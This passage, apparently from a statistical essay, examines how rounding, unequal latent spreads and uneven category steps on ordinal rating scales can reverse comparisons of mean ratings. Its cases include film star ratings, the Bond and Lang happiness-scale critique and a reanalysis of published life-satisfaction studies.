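If a system's texts vary widely in quality, some fall just above a cut-point and others just below one, so their residuals average about 0.5 when the rater rounds up. If this is true of both systems, the residuals cancel and the difference in mean ratings is close to the true gap.

An (2021), in *Sample variance of rounded variables*, gives an exact formula for the mean of rounded values. It equals the true mean, plus a constant that depends on the rounding rule, plus a shift that depends on where the values lie relative to the cut-points. The constant is the same for both systems, so only the shifts can change their order. For normally distributed values, the shift shrinks very quickly as the standard deviation grows:

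| Standard deviation, in categories | Largest possible shift in the mean, in categories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | Less than one billionth |

The formula assumes that the categories continue forever in both directions, so it does not cover judgements concentrated in the top or bottom category. Away from the ends, rounding has a negligible effect if the standard deviation is at least half a category.

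Rounding can still reverse the preference if only one system lacks this variation. Suppose X's texts are all worth exactly 2, and Y's are normally distributed around 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Rounding up adds nothing to X's mean and about 0.5 to Y's, so the mean ratings are 2.0 for X and 2.2 for Y. Y is rated higher even though only X's texts cluster near a cut-point.

Noise in the rater's judgement has the same smoothing effect, even when every text is equally good. Engineers add noise to signals before rounding them for this reason, a technique called dithering. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) contains a short proof that noise spread evenly over a range exactly one rounding step wide cancels the rounding error on average. A value 30 percent of the way from one level to the next then rounds up 30 percent of the time, so the average of the rounded values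 equals the original.

Suppose the rater's judgement of each text in the original example shifts at random by up to half a category either way. The mean ratings become 2.4 for X and 2.2 for Y, which matches the true gap of 0.2. Smaller shifts would also restore the order, as long as they can exceed 0.3 of a category.

Human raters may be close to this level. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later re-rated some of the pairs. In 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

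These counts give a rough estimate of the noise. If judgements fall evenly relative to the cut-points, the chance that two ratings differ is about equal to the average distance between the two underlying judgements, measured in categories. That distance is between 0.21 and 0.33, which for normally distributed noise means a standard deviation of about 0.18 to 0.30. With the lower standard deviation, the mean ratings in the example still reverse the preference, at 2.29 for X and 2.36 for Y. With the higher one, they don't, and X leads by 2.37 to 2.25. Twenty-four repeats are too few to show which estimate is more accurate, and people may be more or less consistent when they rate quality instead of similarity.

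LLM judges may provide less of this smoothing. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the same 50 research papers twice, and the model's scores were more reproducible. The paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias on every run. A perfectly consistent judge also makes the same rounding error every time, so repeating the rating does not reduce it.

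### How likely the required pattern is

The theorem proves that reversals can happen, but not how often they do. A reversal requires both a small true gap and mean residuals that differ by more than that gap. Two systems of similar quality often have similar residuals. For instance, if a developer improves every text slightly, the new system dominates the old one and no reversal can occur.

Evidence suggests that this rounding usually has little effect in surveys. Kaiser and Lepinteur credit the economists Bond and Lang with showing in 2019 that grouping answers into categories can flip the sign of a regression coefficient even when people use the scale linearly. To see whether this matters in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur related life satisfaction to characteristics such as age, income and unemployment, first using the 0 to 10 answers and then the more exact answers. The two sets of coefficients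 were nearly identical, and no difference was statistically significant.

That is good evidence for surveys with eleven categories, in which people within each group differ widely. It is weaker evidence for a five-point comparison of two systems, one of which may produce texts of almost constant quality, as a customer-service program with a handful of stock replies would. A reversal requires the better system's texts to be near the top of their categories, the worse system's to be just above the cut-points, or both.

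Tuning a system to raise its mean rating could produce this second pattern. If raters round up, improving a text from 1.9 to 2.1 raises its rating by a full point, while improving one from 1.2 to 1.9 leaves its rating unchanged. A developer who selects changes by their effect on the mean rating would therefore favor those that push texts just over a cut-point.

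## Different spreads behind the same categories

The one-category bound holds because every category in that example has a lower and an upper limit. On most real items, the end categories are open. A 5 covers everything above the last cut-point, from a very good meal to the best of someone's life, and a 1 covers everything below the first. If judgements of one option spread more widely than those of another, more of them fall far into these open categories, where each gets the same number however extreme it is. The resulting error can be any size, and it can reverse the order of two options even when the steps are equal and everyone uses the same cut-points.

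### The ordered-probit formulas

Statisticians usually study this problem with ordered probit, a model that treats ratings as a normally distributed latent judgement sliced at cut-points. Suppose the judgements of an option have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cut-points are θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The probability of a rating of k is the area under the normal curve between the two cut-points around category k:

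P(rating = k) = Φ((θₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((θₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The outer limits of the end categories are minus and plus infinity. A rating climbs one step for every cut-point that the judgement exceeds, so

mean rating = 1 + Σ Φ((μ − θₖ)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the cut-points.

Ratings alone can't determine the mean, the standard deviation and all the cut-points. Adding 10 to the mean and every cut-point leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the mean, the standard deviation and every cut-point. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a tutorial chapter on these models, therefore fixes two values by convention. One convention sets the first cut-point at 1.5 and the last at half a point below the top category number, which keeps the latent scale close to the original 1 to 5. Another sets the mean to 0 and the standard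 deviation to 1. With several groups, an analyst can fix the values for a reference group and estimate the others relative to it, as *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) does. "Heteroskedastic" means that each group may have its own spread.

### A reversal larger than one category

In one example, a five-category scale has cut-points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. People judge option A consistently from one occasion to the next, but their judgments of option B vary widely.

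| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Latent standard deviation | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Share above 1.5 | 100% | 87.8% |
| Share above 2.5 | 100% | 79.8% |
| Share above 3.5 | 98.6% | 69.1% |
| Share above 4.5 | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Mean rating | 4.57 | 3.93 |

B is better by 0.4 on the latent scale, but its mean rating is 0.63 lower. Most of the error comes from the top category. B's judgements above 4.5 average about 7.1 but count as 5, which lowers B's mean by 1.18. Its judgements below 1.5 average about 0 but count as 1, which raises the mean by only 0.12. A's judgements above 4.5 average 4.9, so counting them as 5 barely changes A's mean.

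A has a larger share of judgements than B above every cut-point, so A dominates in the ratings and no recoding can put B first. The two latent distributions cross at 4.52, and B has the larger share above any level higher than that. All four cut-points lie below 4.52, so B's advantage falls entirely within the top category and doesn't show in the ratings.

This error can be arbitrarily large. As B's standard deviation grows, its share above each cut-point approaches one half, and its mean rating approaches 3. An option with a latent mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1,000 would get a mean rating of 3.15, far below A's.

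A wide spread thus pulls the mean rating toward the middle of the scale, which lowers the ratings of options that people mostly like and raises the ratings of those they mostly dislike. If we flip the example so that A has a latent mean of 1.4 and B a latent mean of 1.0, the mean ratings are 1.43 for A and 2.07 for B. B is the worse option but gets the higher rating because of its wider spread.

Finer categories reduce rounding error but do little to correct the reversal here. If raters could mark any point on a line from 1 to 5, and put judgements beyond either end at that end, the means would be 4.54 for A and 3.93 for B, almost the same as before. A longer scale helps. With four more categories above the fifth, at the same spacing, the means would be 4.60 for A and 5.00 for B, which matches the true gap, but few items have that much room above the typical answer.

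### Why equal spread rules it out

Suppose both options have the same standard deviation and the same cut-points, and B has the higher latent mean. Then (μ − θₖ)/σ is larger for B at every cut-point, so B has the larger share above each one. B therefore dominates, and its mean rating is higher under any coding. The same is true for non-normal distributions, as long as the two options' distributions differ only by a shift along the scale.

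Unequal spread makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. In the example, B keeps its lead until its standard deviation exceeds about 1.13, a little over twice A's.

The spread may come from real differences between outcomes, from differences between raters, or from one rater's uncertainty. Such uncertainty limits the earlier result about one rater and two single outcomes, where the long-run averages came out in the right order because mood and attention shifted both judgements by the same amounts. If a rater knows A well but is very unsure about B, the average ratings can remain in the wrong order however many times the rater repeats them.

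Analysts who look only at the category numbers may underestimate how different the spreads are. Bürkner and Vuorre warn that methods treating ratings as plain numbers cannot account for unequal latent variances and sometimes cannot detect them. In the example, the ratings for A and B have standard deviations of 0.52 and 1.44, so B looks less than three times as variable as A, although it is actually six times as variable.

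### False alarms, misses and inversions

Liddell and Kruschke made this mechanism widely known among psychologists in the same article as their survey of journals. The survey covered 68 papers, according to the teaching slides *Ordinal Models*. The article's central illustration plots the mean rating against the latent mean, with a separate curve for each latent standard deviation. The curves diverge, so the same mean rating can come from very different latent means.

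They distinguish three errors. In a false alarm, the latent means are equal but the mean ratings differ. In a miss, the latent means differ but the mean ratings don't. An inversion is what this reference calls a reversal. All three occur if we keep A as it was and change only B's latent mean:

| B's latent mean | True lead of B over A | B's mean rating | Lead of B in the ratings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
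| 4.6 | 0 | 3.76 | −0.80 | False alarm |
| 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.93 | −0.63 | Inversion |
| 7.0 | 2.4 | 4.58 | 0.01 | Miss |

B has to be well over two categories better than A before the ratings even tie.

The defense of ordinary tests doesn't cover false alarms like this one, where the options have equal latent means but unequal spreads. With enough ratings, a t-test will almost always favor A, even though the other option is exactly as good.

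Liddell and Kruschke's objection to averaging several items is too strong for unequal steps, but it usually holds for unequal spread. If ten items share the cut-points above, A averages 4.57 and B 3.93 on each item, so averaging all ten leaves the order reversed. Averaging can correct the order if the items cover different parts of the range. If one of these items is paired with a more demanding one, with cut-points at 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5, the two-item averages are 2.80 for A and 3.00 for B, which is the right order. Test designers often include harder and easier questions for this reason, but people who write satisfaction surveys rarely do.

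### The film ratings

Liddell and Kruschke analyzed real star ratings of films, in which viewers give each film one to five stars. The ordered probit model gives each film its own latent mean and standard deviation but uses the same cut-points for all films. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), a blog post about 30 of the films, compares this model with one that treats the stars as numbers but is otherwise the same. The two rankings differ considerably. For example, the ordered probit model puts film 10 well above film 26, while the numerical model puts it below.

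*Ordinal Models* compares another pair, films 5 and 10. In a Welch's t-test, film 10's mean rating is 0.14 standard deviations higher than film 5's (interval 0.04 to 0.23), but in an ordered probit model its latent mean is 0.20 lower (interval 0.09 to 0.31). Welch's test allows the two sets of ratings to have different variances, which corrects the standard error but doesn't change the difference in mean ratings. The slides describe the pair as cherry-picked, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

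Film 5 in the data is *Miss Sloane*, a political thriller. Of its 1,201 ratings, 66 percent are fives and 15 percent are ones. A normal distribution with 15 percent of its area below 1.5 and 66 percent above 4.5 has a mean of about 6.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.8, which puts the film's latent mean about two units above the last cut-point. This distribution also closely predicts the shares of the middle ratings.

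The model's mean for the film is 6.5, although nobody could give more than a 5, because the many ones imply a wide spread and a normal curve is symmetric, so the model makes the upper half as wide as the lower half. But perhaps the film had two audiences, a small one that hated it and a large one that liked it about as much as people like other good films. That would fit the same ratings, but the film's mean would be much lower than 6.5, and the t-test might have put the films in the right order.

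The blog post argues that ordered probit describes the ratings far more accurately, and that viewers should therefore watch film 10 before film 26. The first claim is well supported. Thirty films with five categories supply 120 independent shares, and the model fits them with only about 62 numbers, so a close fit shows that we can find one scale on which viewers' judgements of all the films look roughly normal. It doesn't show whether the average on that scale measures how much people value a film.

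### When the latent means contradict the categories

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang had raised this problem for happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, begin with two invented groups:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A dominates, so it has the higher mean under every coding. With the categories numbered 0, 1 and 2, the means are 0.65 and 0.60. An ordinary ordered probit, which gives both groups the same standard deviation, also puts A ahead by 0.07 standard deviations.

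But a shared standard deviation doesn't suit these data. If A were just B shifted upward, A would also have fewer people in the bottom category, and it doesn't. So Bond and Lang let the standard deviations differ. They keep the same cut-points for everyone and set them to 0 and 1. For group A, 55 percent of people are below 0 and 80 percent are below 1:

Φ(−μ/σ) = 0.55, so −μ/σ = 0.126

Φ((1 − μ)/σ) = 0.80, so (1 − μ)/σ = 0.842

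Subtracting the first line from the second gives 1/σ = 0.716. Group A therefore has a standard deviation of 1.40 and a mean of −0.126 × 1.40 = −0.18. For group B, 85 percent are below 1, so the second value is 1.036 instead of 0.842. That gives a standard deviation of 1.10 and a mean of −0.14, so group B is now happier on average.

The extra "very happy" people in group A lower its estimated mean because they imply a wider spread. The curve is symmetric and more than half of each group is below 0, so a wider spread moves the mean further down. In effect, the model uses group A's happiest members to infer that its unhappiest members are more miserable than group B's, although the survey didn't measure how miserable they were.

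In a more extreme version, 55 percent of both groups are "not too happy", the rest of A are "very happy", and the rest of B are only "pretty happy". A normal distribution can leave the middle category empty only if its standard deviation is infinite, so A's estimated mean falls to minus infinity. B's judgements all cluster around 0, so its mean is also near 0. Every member of A gave an answer at least as high as their counterpart in B, yet A is estimated to be infinitely less happy. Bond and Lang note that results of this kind arise, with normal and similar curves, when the median answer is in an end category, as it is for *Miss Sloane*, whose median rating is a 5.

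### Reversing almost any ranking of latent means

The deeper objection is that the order of the latent means can depend on the scale we choose, even when the categories and the latent means agree. Suppose we stretch some parts of the latent scale and compress others, without changing the order of any two judgements, and move the cut-points to match. Every rater still gives the same rating, so the new scale fits the data exactly as well as the old one, but the averages on it can be in a different order.

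Bond and Lang prove that this is always possible if two groups follow the same kind of curve with different spreads. Their proof covers any distribution whose cumulative share can be written as F((u − m)/s), where m is the center and s the spread, including the normal and the logistic. The two cumulative curves meet where (u − m₁)/s₁ = (u − m₂)/s₂, which gives

u* = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

Whenever the spreads differ, the formula gives a finite value, so the curves cross. Neither group then dominates, and some increasing transformation reverses the means. This is the earlier result about recoding, applied to the latent scale instead of the category numbers. For options A and B, the curves cross at 4.52.

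The transformation need not be exotic. If a judgement u is normally distributed, then e^(cu) has mean exp(cμ + c²σ²/2) for any positive c. That mean rises with the variance, and for a large enough c the variance matters more than μ, so the group with the wider spread comes out ahead. If the group with the wider spread is already ahead, −e^(−cu) does the opposite. Its mean is −exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2), which falls as the variance rises. In a companion paper from 2018, Bond and Lang solve for the value at which two groups tie:

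c = |2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²)|

In the reversal at the start of the section, B had the higher latent mean and the wider spread, so we use −e^(−cu), with c = 0.8/8.75 = 0.091. On the new scale, each unit is worth e^(−0.091), or 91 percent, of the unit below it. If each further unit of quality adds even 10 percent less than the last, A has the higher true mean and the ratings had the right order.

That change is mild. Bond and Lang compare such transformations with the distribution of American incomes, where a few large values pull the mean up to the 74th percentile, 24 percentile points above the median. At the tie, B's mean is about 5 percentile points from its median.

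Their own puzzling example is just as easy to reverse. Group B had the slightly higher mean and group A the wider spread, so e^(cu) reverses the order of the means once c exceeds the formula's value of 0.10. If each unit of happiness is worth over about 11 percent more than the one below it, group A is happier on average, as the categories suggested.

Bond and Lang argue that when the spreads differ, as the ratings themselves suggest they do, a simple transformation reverses the order of the means. They distinguish this from the objection, which they call trite, that a few people in the top category could always be ecstatic beyond measure. Within the model, the reversal can be avoided only if the variances are identical, and Bond and Lang insist on "exactly equal" in the version published in 2019. A test can't establish that two variances are equal, even if it finds no difference between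 them. Bond and Lang then apply such transformations to nine well-known findings about happiness.

### Which mean is the true one

Liddell and Kruschke agree with Bond and Lang that mean ratings can mislead when spreads differ, but the two pairs disagree about what ordered probit provides instead. Liddell and Kruschke treat the latent mean as the true value, which the mean rating distorts. This is correct in a simulation, because the researcher chose the latent means. With real films or people, the latent mean depends on the assumption that judgements are normally distributed on the scale that matters, and Bond and Lang argue that ratings cannot test that assumption.

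A good fit doesn't show that an ordered probit model uses the right scale for averaging. With three categories, two groups and separate spreads, the model has as many free parameters as there are independent shares to explain, so it always fits. Each extra category adds one real check when the two groups share their cut-points, but passing it shows only that some scale exists on which both groups are normally distributed. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) stresses that sharing the cut-points doesn't solve the problem either.

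Bond and Lang seem right about this. How much their objection matters depends on where the spread comes from, which neither side emphasizes enough.

Suppose each option has a single fixed value, and judgements vary only because the rater is unsure. Stretching the scale can't change which of two fixed values is higher. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the median judgement equals the value, and in a normal distribution the median is also the mean. The order of the latent means is then the true preference on any scale, and mean ratings that reverse it are wrong. The estimate is still uncertain, because the ratings don't show where the median lies within the top category.

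If the spread comes from outcomes that differ in quality, how much better one outcome is than another matters. For one person choosing between two restaurants, the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities determine how much better, so we can't replace u with −e^(−cu). There is a fact about whether this diner prefers A or B, but we can't determine it from the ratings, and the scale on which judgements look normal may not be the diner's utility scale. Bond and Lang describe happiness as ordinal, but say that their argument also works if a true interval scale exists and nobody knows it.

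Averages across people may not have a true order at all. Preferences over gambles provide no common unit, so someone first has to decide how to compare one person's happiness with another's. The claim that ratings reversed the true order is therefore incomplete without the scale on which that order holds.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Most published ordered probit models rely on the simplest assumption, left unstated, that all options have the same spread. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that using such a model means assuming in advance that the ranking can be known. The equal-spread assumption is hard to defend where the spreads visibly differ.

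If a clinic cares only whether patients are not depressed, mildly depressed or severely depressed, variation within a category is irrelevant, and dominance in the ratings settles the comparison. Bond and Lang express some sympathy for focusing on categories, but they offer pay as a counterexample. Most actors earn very little, but their average pay is fairly high because a few earn a great deal. If we group incomes into three bands, one occupation can dominate another and still have the lower average.

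A weaker assumption restricts the shape of the transformation. Bond and Lang suggest a "Tolstoy assumption", named after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, that unhappiness varies far more than happiness. This rules out transformations that stretch the top of the scale, so a ranking holds if only those could reverse it. A researcher can also report where the latent curves cross. If they cross at the 95th percentile, the ranking holds as long as differences among the lower 95 percent matter more than those among the top 5. The curves for A and B cross at the 44th percentile, so few readers would accept a ranking on this basis.

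*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* recommends comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change their order. A normal curve is symmetric, so the means from an ordinary ordered probit are also medians. B's median is above A's on every scale, but both are in the top category, so their order still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If they were in different categories, the ratings alone would be enough to order them. The median also measures something different from the mean. The customer of the two travel agencies preferred the one with the lower median rating, because Amsterdam was so bad.

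Bond and Lang show that, for three categories and without any assumption about the shape of the distributions, we can rank A's mean above B's only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and A's share of the highest answers is at least as large as B's share of the middle ones. None of the comparisons they examined met this condition. Weaker conclusions are still possible. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* identifies patterns of answers that show two groups differ in level or in spread, but not which. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that regressions on ratings can be informative about a weighted average of the effects of some cause on happiness, but still cannot rank two groups by average happiness.

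Other evidence could set the scale. Bond and Lang set the scale of school test scores by tying them to pupils' later education and wages. They warn that the answer may depend on which outcome one picks, and ask why one wouldn't study that outcome directly. For an individual's utilities, choices between gambles would set the scale.

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) propose using the time people take to answer. Someone who is very happy says "happy" quickly, while someone close to the cut-point hesitates. Response times therefore provide information that the ratings lack about how judgements are distributed within an open category. Suppose that, at every time limit, at least as many people in group A as in group B have answered "happy", and no more have answered "unhappy". Then A dominates B in latent happiness. This requires speed to depend on distance from the cut-point in a similar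 way across people, although Liu and Netzer show that the method tolerates some random differences.

They tested the idea in an online survey of about 8,000 people. Those who gave a more extreme answer to a follow-up question had answered the original question faster, and the difference was significant at the 1 percent level in 25 of 28 comparisons. With two answer categories, response times were enough to rank the averages in every comparison for attitudes to risk and for satisfaction with work and social life, but in only some comparisons for overall happiness. For patience, they often weren't enough. With three categories, response times were never enough, because people in the middle category can be close to either cut-point and a slow answer doesn't show which one.

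## How often survey findings reverse

Several economists have reanalyzed published surveys, mostly of happiness and life satisfaction, to see how easily the conclusions change with the assumed spacing between answer options. They count the findings that some other spacing would reverse, and measure how unusual that spacing has to be. They can't count actual reversals because nobody observes people's true happiness.

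### Nine findings about happiness

Bond and Lang applied their exponential transformations to nine well-known findings and overturned or altered every one. This doesn't show how often survey findings reverse, because they chose famous results and their method reverses the order of any two means whose spreads differ. The spreads differed in every case they had the data to test. A more informative measure is how skewed happiness has to be for the order to change.

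The constant c in the transformation depends on each survey's units, so findings have to be compared by the percentile of the mean instead. If a group has standard deviation σ before a right-skewed transformation, its mean afterwards lies at percentile Φ(cσ/2). For comparison, mean income in the United States is at the 74th percentile and mean wealth at the 80th. Left-skewed transformations put the mean below the median, so the equivalent positions are the 26th and 20th percentiles.

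| Finding, if happiness is normally distributed | Where the mean lies when the order changes |
|---|---|
| Americans' happiness fell as national income rose | 42nd percentile |
| Married men are happier than single men | 65th |
| People who left high-poverty areas became happier | 70th |
| Women living with children are less happy | 20th |
| Men living with children are less happy | 18th |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | 7th |
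| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | 97th |
| Married women are happier than single women | Below the 1st |

(For comparisons of two groups, the percentile is for the one with the wider spread.)

The first three findings reverse with less skew than American incomes have. The two about children need roughly as much skew as wealth has, and the last three need far more. Bond and Lang find it easy to believe that disabled people would be less happy on average under a broad range of scales. They warn that they tried only one family of transformations, so others might reverse these findings with less skew.

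The remaining findings involve more than two groups. Many studies report that happiness is U-shaped over life, falling until middle age and then rising. Among Danish men, transforming the happiness scale so that happiness is as skewed as wealth turns the U into a steady rise or a steady fall, depending on the direction of the skew. The pattern in France, Spain, Ireland and Portugal hardly changes. When 59 countries are ranked by happiness, Nigeria comes first with a strong right skew and last with an equally strong left skew. The rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.19.

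The ninth finding concerns the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. If life satisfaction is normally distributed, a one-point rise in the unemployment rate lowers average life satisfaction in Europe as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. If the distribution is mildly right-skewed, with the mean near the 59th percentile, the two are equally harmful. The unemployment effect changes sign only when the skew is close to that of incomes, and the estimate is then not statistically significant.

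### When a regression coefficient can change sign

Most survey findings are regression coefficients. A coefficient estimates how much the average rating changes when one variable rises by a unit and the other variables in the model stay the same. Kaiser and Vendrik give a test of whether recoding the categories can change its sign:

1. For every category k except the highest, create an indicator that equals 1 if a person's rating is at or below k, and 0 otherwise.
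2. Regress each indicator on the same variables as the original rating.
3. Compare the signs of the coefficients on the variable of interest.

If the signs all match, no recoding can change the sign of the original coefficient. If they don't, some recoding can.

The proof splits the coefficient into steps, as we did for the difference between two means:

β = −Σ [v(k+1) − v(k)] × bₖ

where bₖ is the coefficient for the indicator "at or below k". Every step is positive, so β can change sign only if some of the bₖ are positive and others negative. In other words, the variable has to push people up in one part of the scale and down in another.

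In the American happiness surveys discussed earlier, the coefficients on national income have mixed signs. The coefficient is −0.0254 for "not too happy" and +0.0535 for "pretty happy or below", so with equal steps β is 0.0254 − 0.0535, or about −0.028. Kaiser and Vendrik think mixed signs indicate an incomplete model, and suggest adding control variables before trying other scales.

Schröder and Yitzhaki showed in 2017 that recoding reverses some real results, but their condition for reversal applied only to regressions with one explanatory variable. Kaiser and Vendrik object that these reversals relied on irregular and rather ad hoc scales. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables they tested.

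The two pairs of economists disagree most clearly about cases like Moving to Opportunity, the neighborhood experiment that offered American families in public housing a voucher to move to an area with less poverty. Among those who moved, 82.6 percent were at least "pretty happy" and 26.2 percent were "very happy", compared with 71.2 and 24.2 percent in the comparison group. Because the movers' share is higher at both levels, no recoding that keeps the three categories in order can give them a lower average.

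Bond and Lang reverse the result anyway, because the comparison group has a larger estimated standard deviation (0.79 against 0.63). They suggest that a few people may have been extremely happy in their old neighborhood and unable to replace what they had there. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative, because they depend on opposite effects in the extreme tail that nobody has observed. That is a fair objection to treating the reversal as likely, but it doesn't rule the reversal out, since a survey with an open top category would not detect such people even if they existed.

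Their other objection is that few people can have used the scale in the way some recodings imply. For example, on an 11-point item, an exponential recoding with c = 1 makes the step from 9 to 10 over 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1.

### How evenly people space the categories

There is little direct evidence on the spacing between points on a rating scale. In 2008, the economist Andrew Oswald proposed one method: have people rate something that we can also measure. If people rate their own height from 0 to 10, we can calculate the average height in centimeters of everyone who picked each number. Oswald's results suggested that the steps between these averages are nearly equal.

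In 2022, Kaiser and Oswald looked instead at what people did after rating their jobs, relationships, housing and health. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, the chance of leaving a job, divorcing, moving or going to hospital changed almost linearly with the earlier rating in British, German and Australian data. This supports equal steps between ratings only if the chance of acting is linear in true satisfaction. Otherwise, a curve in how ratings relate to satisfaction could cancel out a curve in how satisfaction relates to action, producing the same straight line.

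To compare such evidence with published results, Kaiser and Lepinteur needed a measure of how uneven a scale is. They take the standard deviation of the steps between categories and divide it by the largest value possible for a scale of that length:

C = SD(steps) / maximum SD(steps)

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the entire range. If the steps of a scale with K categories add up to 1, their maximum standard deviation is √(K − 2)/(K − 1). In the restaurant example, the diner's steps of 2, 3, 1 and 1 give C = 0.27.

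We can also calculate the smallest C that reduces a coefficient to zero:

C* = |β| / [(K − 1) × √((K − 2)V)]

V is the variance of the bₖ, and the formula holds as long as every step stays positive. A coefficient is harder to reverse if it is large, and easier to reverse if its effect varies more along the scale. C* is 0.2 / (4 × √(3 × 0.1675)), or 0.07, for the two restaurants, and 0.66 for the invented comparison of sad Marines and students.

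In the first version of their study, from July 2025, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated C for a sample of 1,268 people in the United Kingdom, using four methods:

- **A linear prompt.** Half the sample rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 as usual. The other half first read an instruction to treat the steps as equal. Any difference between the two distributions indicates uneven steps, provided that people followed the instruction.
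- **Height.** People rated how tall they were from 0 to 10, and later gave their actual height.
- **Weight.** The same procedure, with weight.
- **Sliders.** People moved markers along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them. Only those who passed a comprehension test, 82 percent, went on to this task.

A revised version from June 2026 adds a survey of 1,127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, along with results from a master's thesis in which people stated the size of each gap directly.

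| Method | C in 2025 | C in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prompt | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Height | 0.111 | 0.137 and 0.140 |
| Weight | 0.151 | 0.171 and 0.235 |
| Sliders | 0.105 | 0.174 |
| Stated gaps | – | 0.124 |

The higher slider estimate came after the task changed. In 2025, leaving the sliders alone meant reporting equal steps, and 42 percent of people said their steps were equal. In 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur started the sliders at random positions and corrected for people who moved them only part of the way. About 36 percent still said they wanted equal spacing, and very few had a C above 0.5.

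The methods agree fairly well on how uneven the steps are, but not on which steps are larger. The linear prompt suggests that categories 0 to 4 are slightly wider than the rest, while the height ratings suggest that 3 and 4 are narrower and 8 to 10 are wider. If all the methods were measuring the same curve, their estimates should have similar shapes, so part of the estimated C may be noise. Because C can't be negative, sampling error alone pushes the estimate above zero. A confidence interval that excludes zero is therefore weak evidence that people use unequal steps.

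This would make the true scale closer to linear than the estimates suggest. But every estimate comes from an 11-point item with numbered categories, which may encourage people to think in equal steps. None of them measures how far apart people place "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy".

### What happened in 73 papers

Kaiser and Lepinteur then collected the studies of life satisfaction and happiness that leading economics journals published between 2010 and May 2025. They reproduced 72 of the 97 eligible papers for the first version and 73 for the revision, which covers 28,522 coefficients. For each coefficient, they calculated whether any recoding could change its sign, and how large C would have to be for that to happen.

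About 60 percent of survey findings can change sign under some recoding. In 2025, Kaiser and Lepinteur called a recoding plausible if C was below 0.15. Within that limit, 18 percent of findings could change sign, which they rounded to 20. In 2026 they raised the limit to 0.20, based on the new slider results, and the share rose to about 25 percent. The set of papers had hardly changed, so almost all of the increase comes from the new limit.

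These percentages overstate how often published conclusions are at risk. Only 6 percent of the coefficients appear in the main text of a paper, and 81 percent were never printed. Most of those are for control variables such as age or marital status, and many are close to zero. A coefficient indistinguishable from zero can easily change sign, but that is not a reversal in the sense used here.

Almost none of the coefficients that a paper discusses and that are significant at the 5 percent level change sign within the plausible range. Kaiser and Lepinteur also list the main results of 27 papers on the causes of wellbeing. About a third of the significant results can change sign under some recoding, but 95 percent of those require a C above 0.20, so fewer than one in fifty significant results change sign at or below that value. One exception is in a 2010 study of income comparisons by Clark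 and Senik, where the negative coefficient for comparing one's income with unspecified "others" changes sign at C = 0.138. In the same study, the effect of income can't change sign under any recoding.

The calculation also picks the most damaging recoding for each coefficient separately. But people space a given scale in only one way, or at least have one average spacing, and it can't be the worst case for every coefficient at once. So even if C is 0.20, uneven steps should reverse well under 25 percent of the signs.

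The limit of 0.20 is stricter for short scales than for long ones. Suppose the steps on an 11-point scale grow in the proportions 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, so that the values follow a parabola. This gives C = 0.19, which counts as plausible. The same parabola gives 0.32 on a five-point scale, 0.38 on a four-point scale and 0.50 on a three-point scale. The American result on national income and happiness, which uses three categories, changes sign at C = 0.36. This is above the limit, but it only requires one step to be about twice as large as the other, and Kaiser and Vendrik accept that people might answer in this way.

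About 41 percent of the coefficients come from four-point or five-point scales, so this matters for the overall count. Kaiser and Lepinteur noticed in 2025 that C is not comparable between scales of different lengths. They proposed a correction but left it out of their main results. Including it would probably raise the share of plausible reversals.

### Safer designs and significance levels

The best predictor of a stable sign is the t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. A coefficient with a t-statistic about 4.6 times as large is 27.5 percentage points less likely to change sign under some recoding. This is probably partly due to chance, because in a small or noisy sample the bₖ can differ in sign even if the variable moves everyone in the same direction.

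Coefficients from natural experiments, randomized trials and policy reforms are 17 percentage points less likely to be reversible than those on ordinary personal characteristics, and still 9 points less likely when the t-statistics are equal. Coefficients on variables that change over time are also less likely to be reversible than those on fixed ones such as sex. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's regressions, coefficients on macroeconomic indicators are 14.5 points more likely to be reversible, and this difference disappears only after allowing for their t-statistics. Yet Kaiser and Lepinteur list macroeconomic shocks among the safer sources of evidence in their closing discussion.

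Recoding changes statistical significance more often than it changes the sign. About 85 percent of the discussed coefficients with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance under some plausible recoding, but 95 percent of those with p-values below 0.001 stay significant at the 5 percent level under every recoding. About 30 percent of the results that were not significant become significant under a plausible recoding with uneven steps, so a researcher who tries several scales can easily find a significant result.

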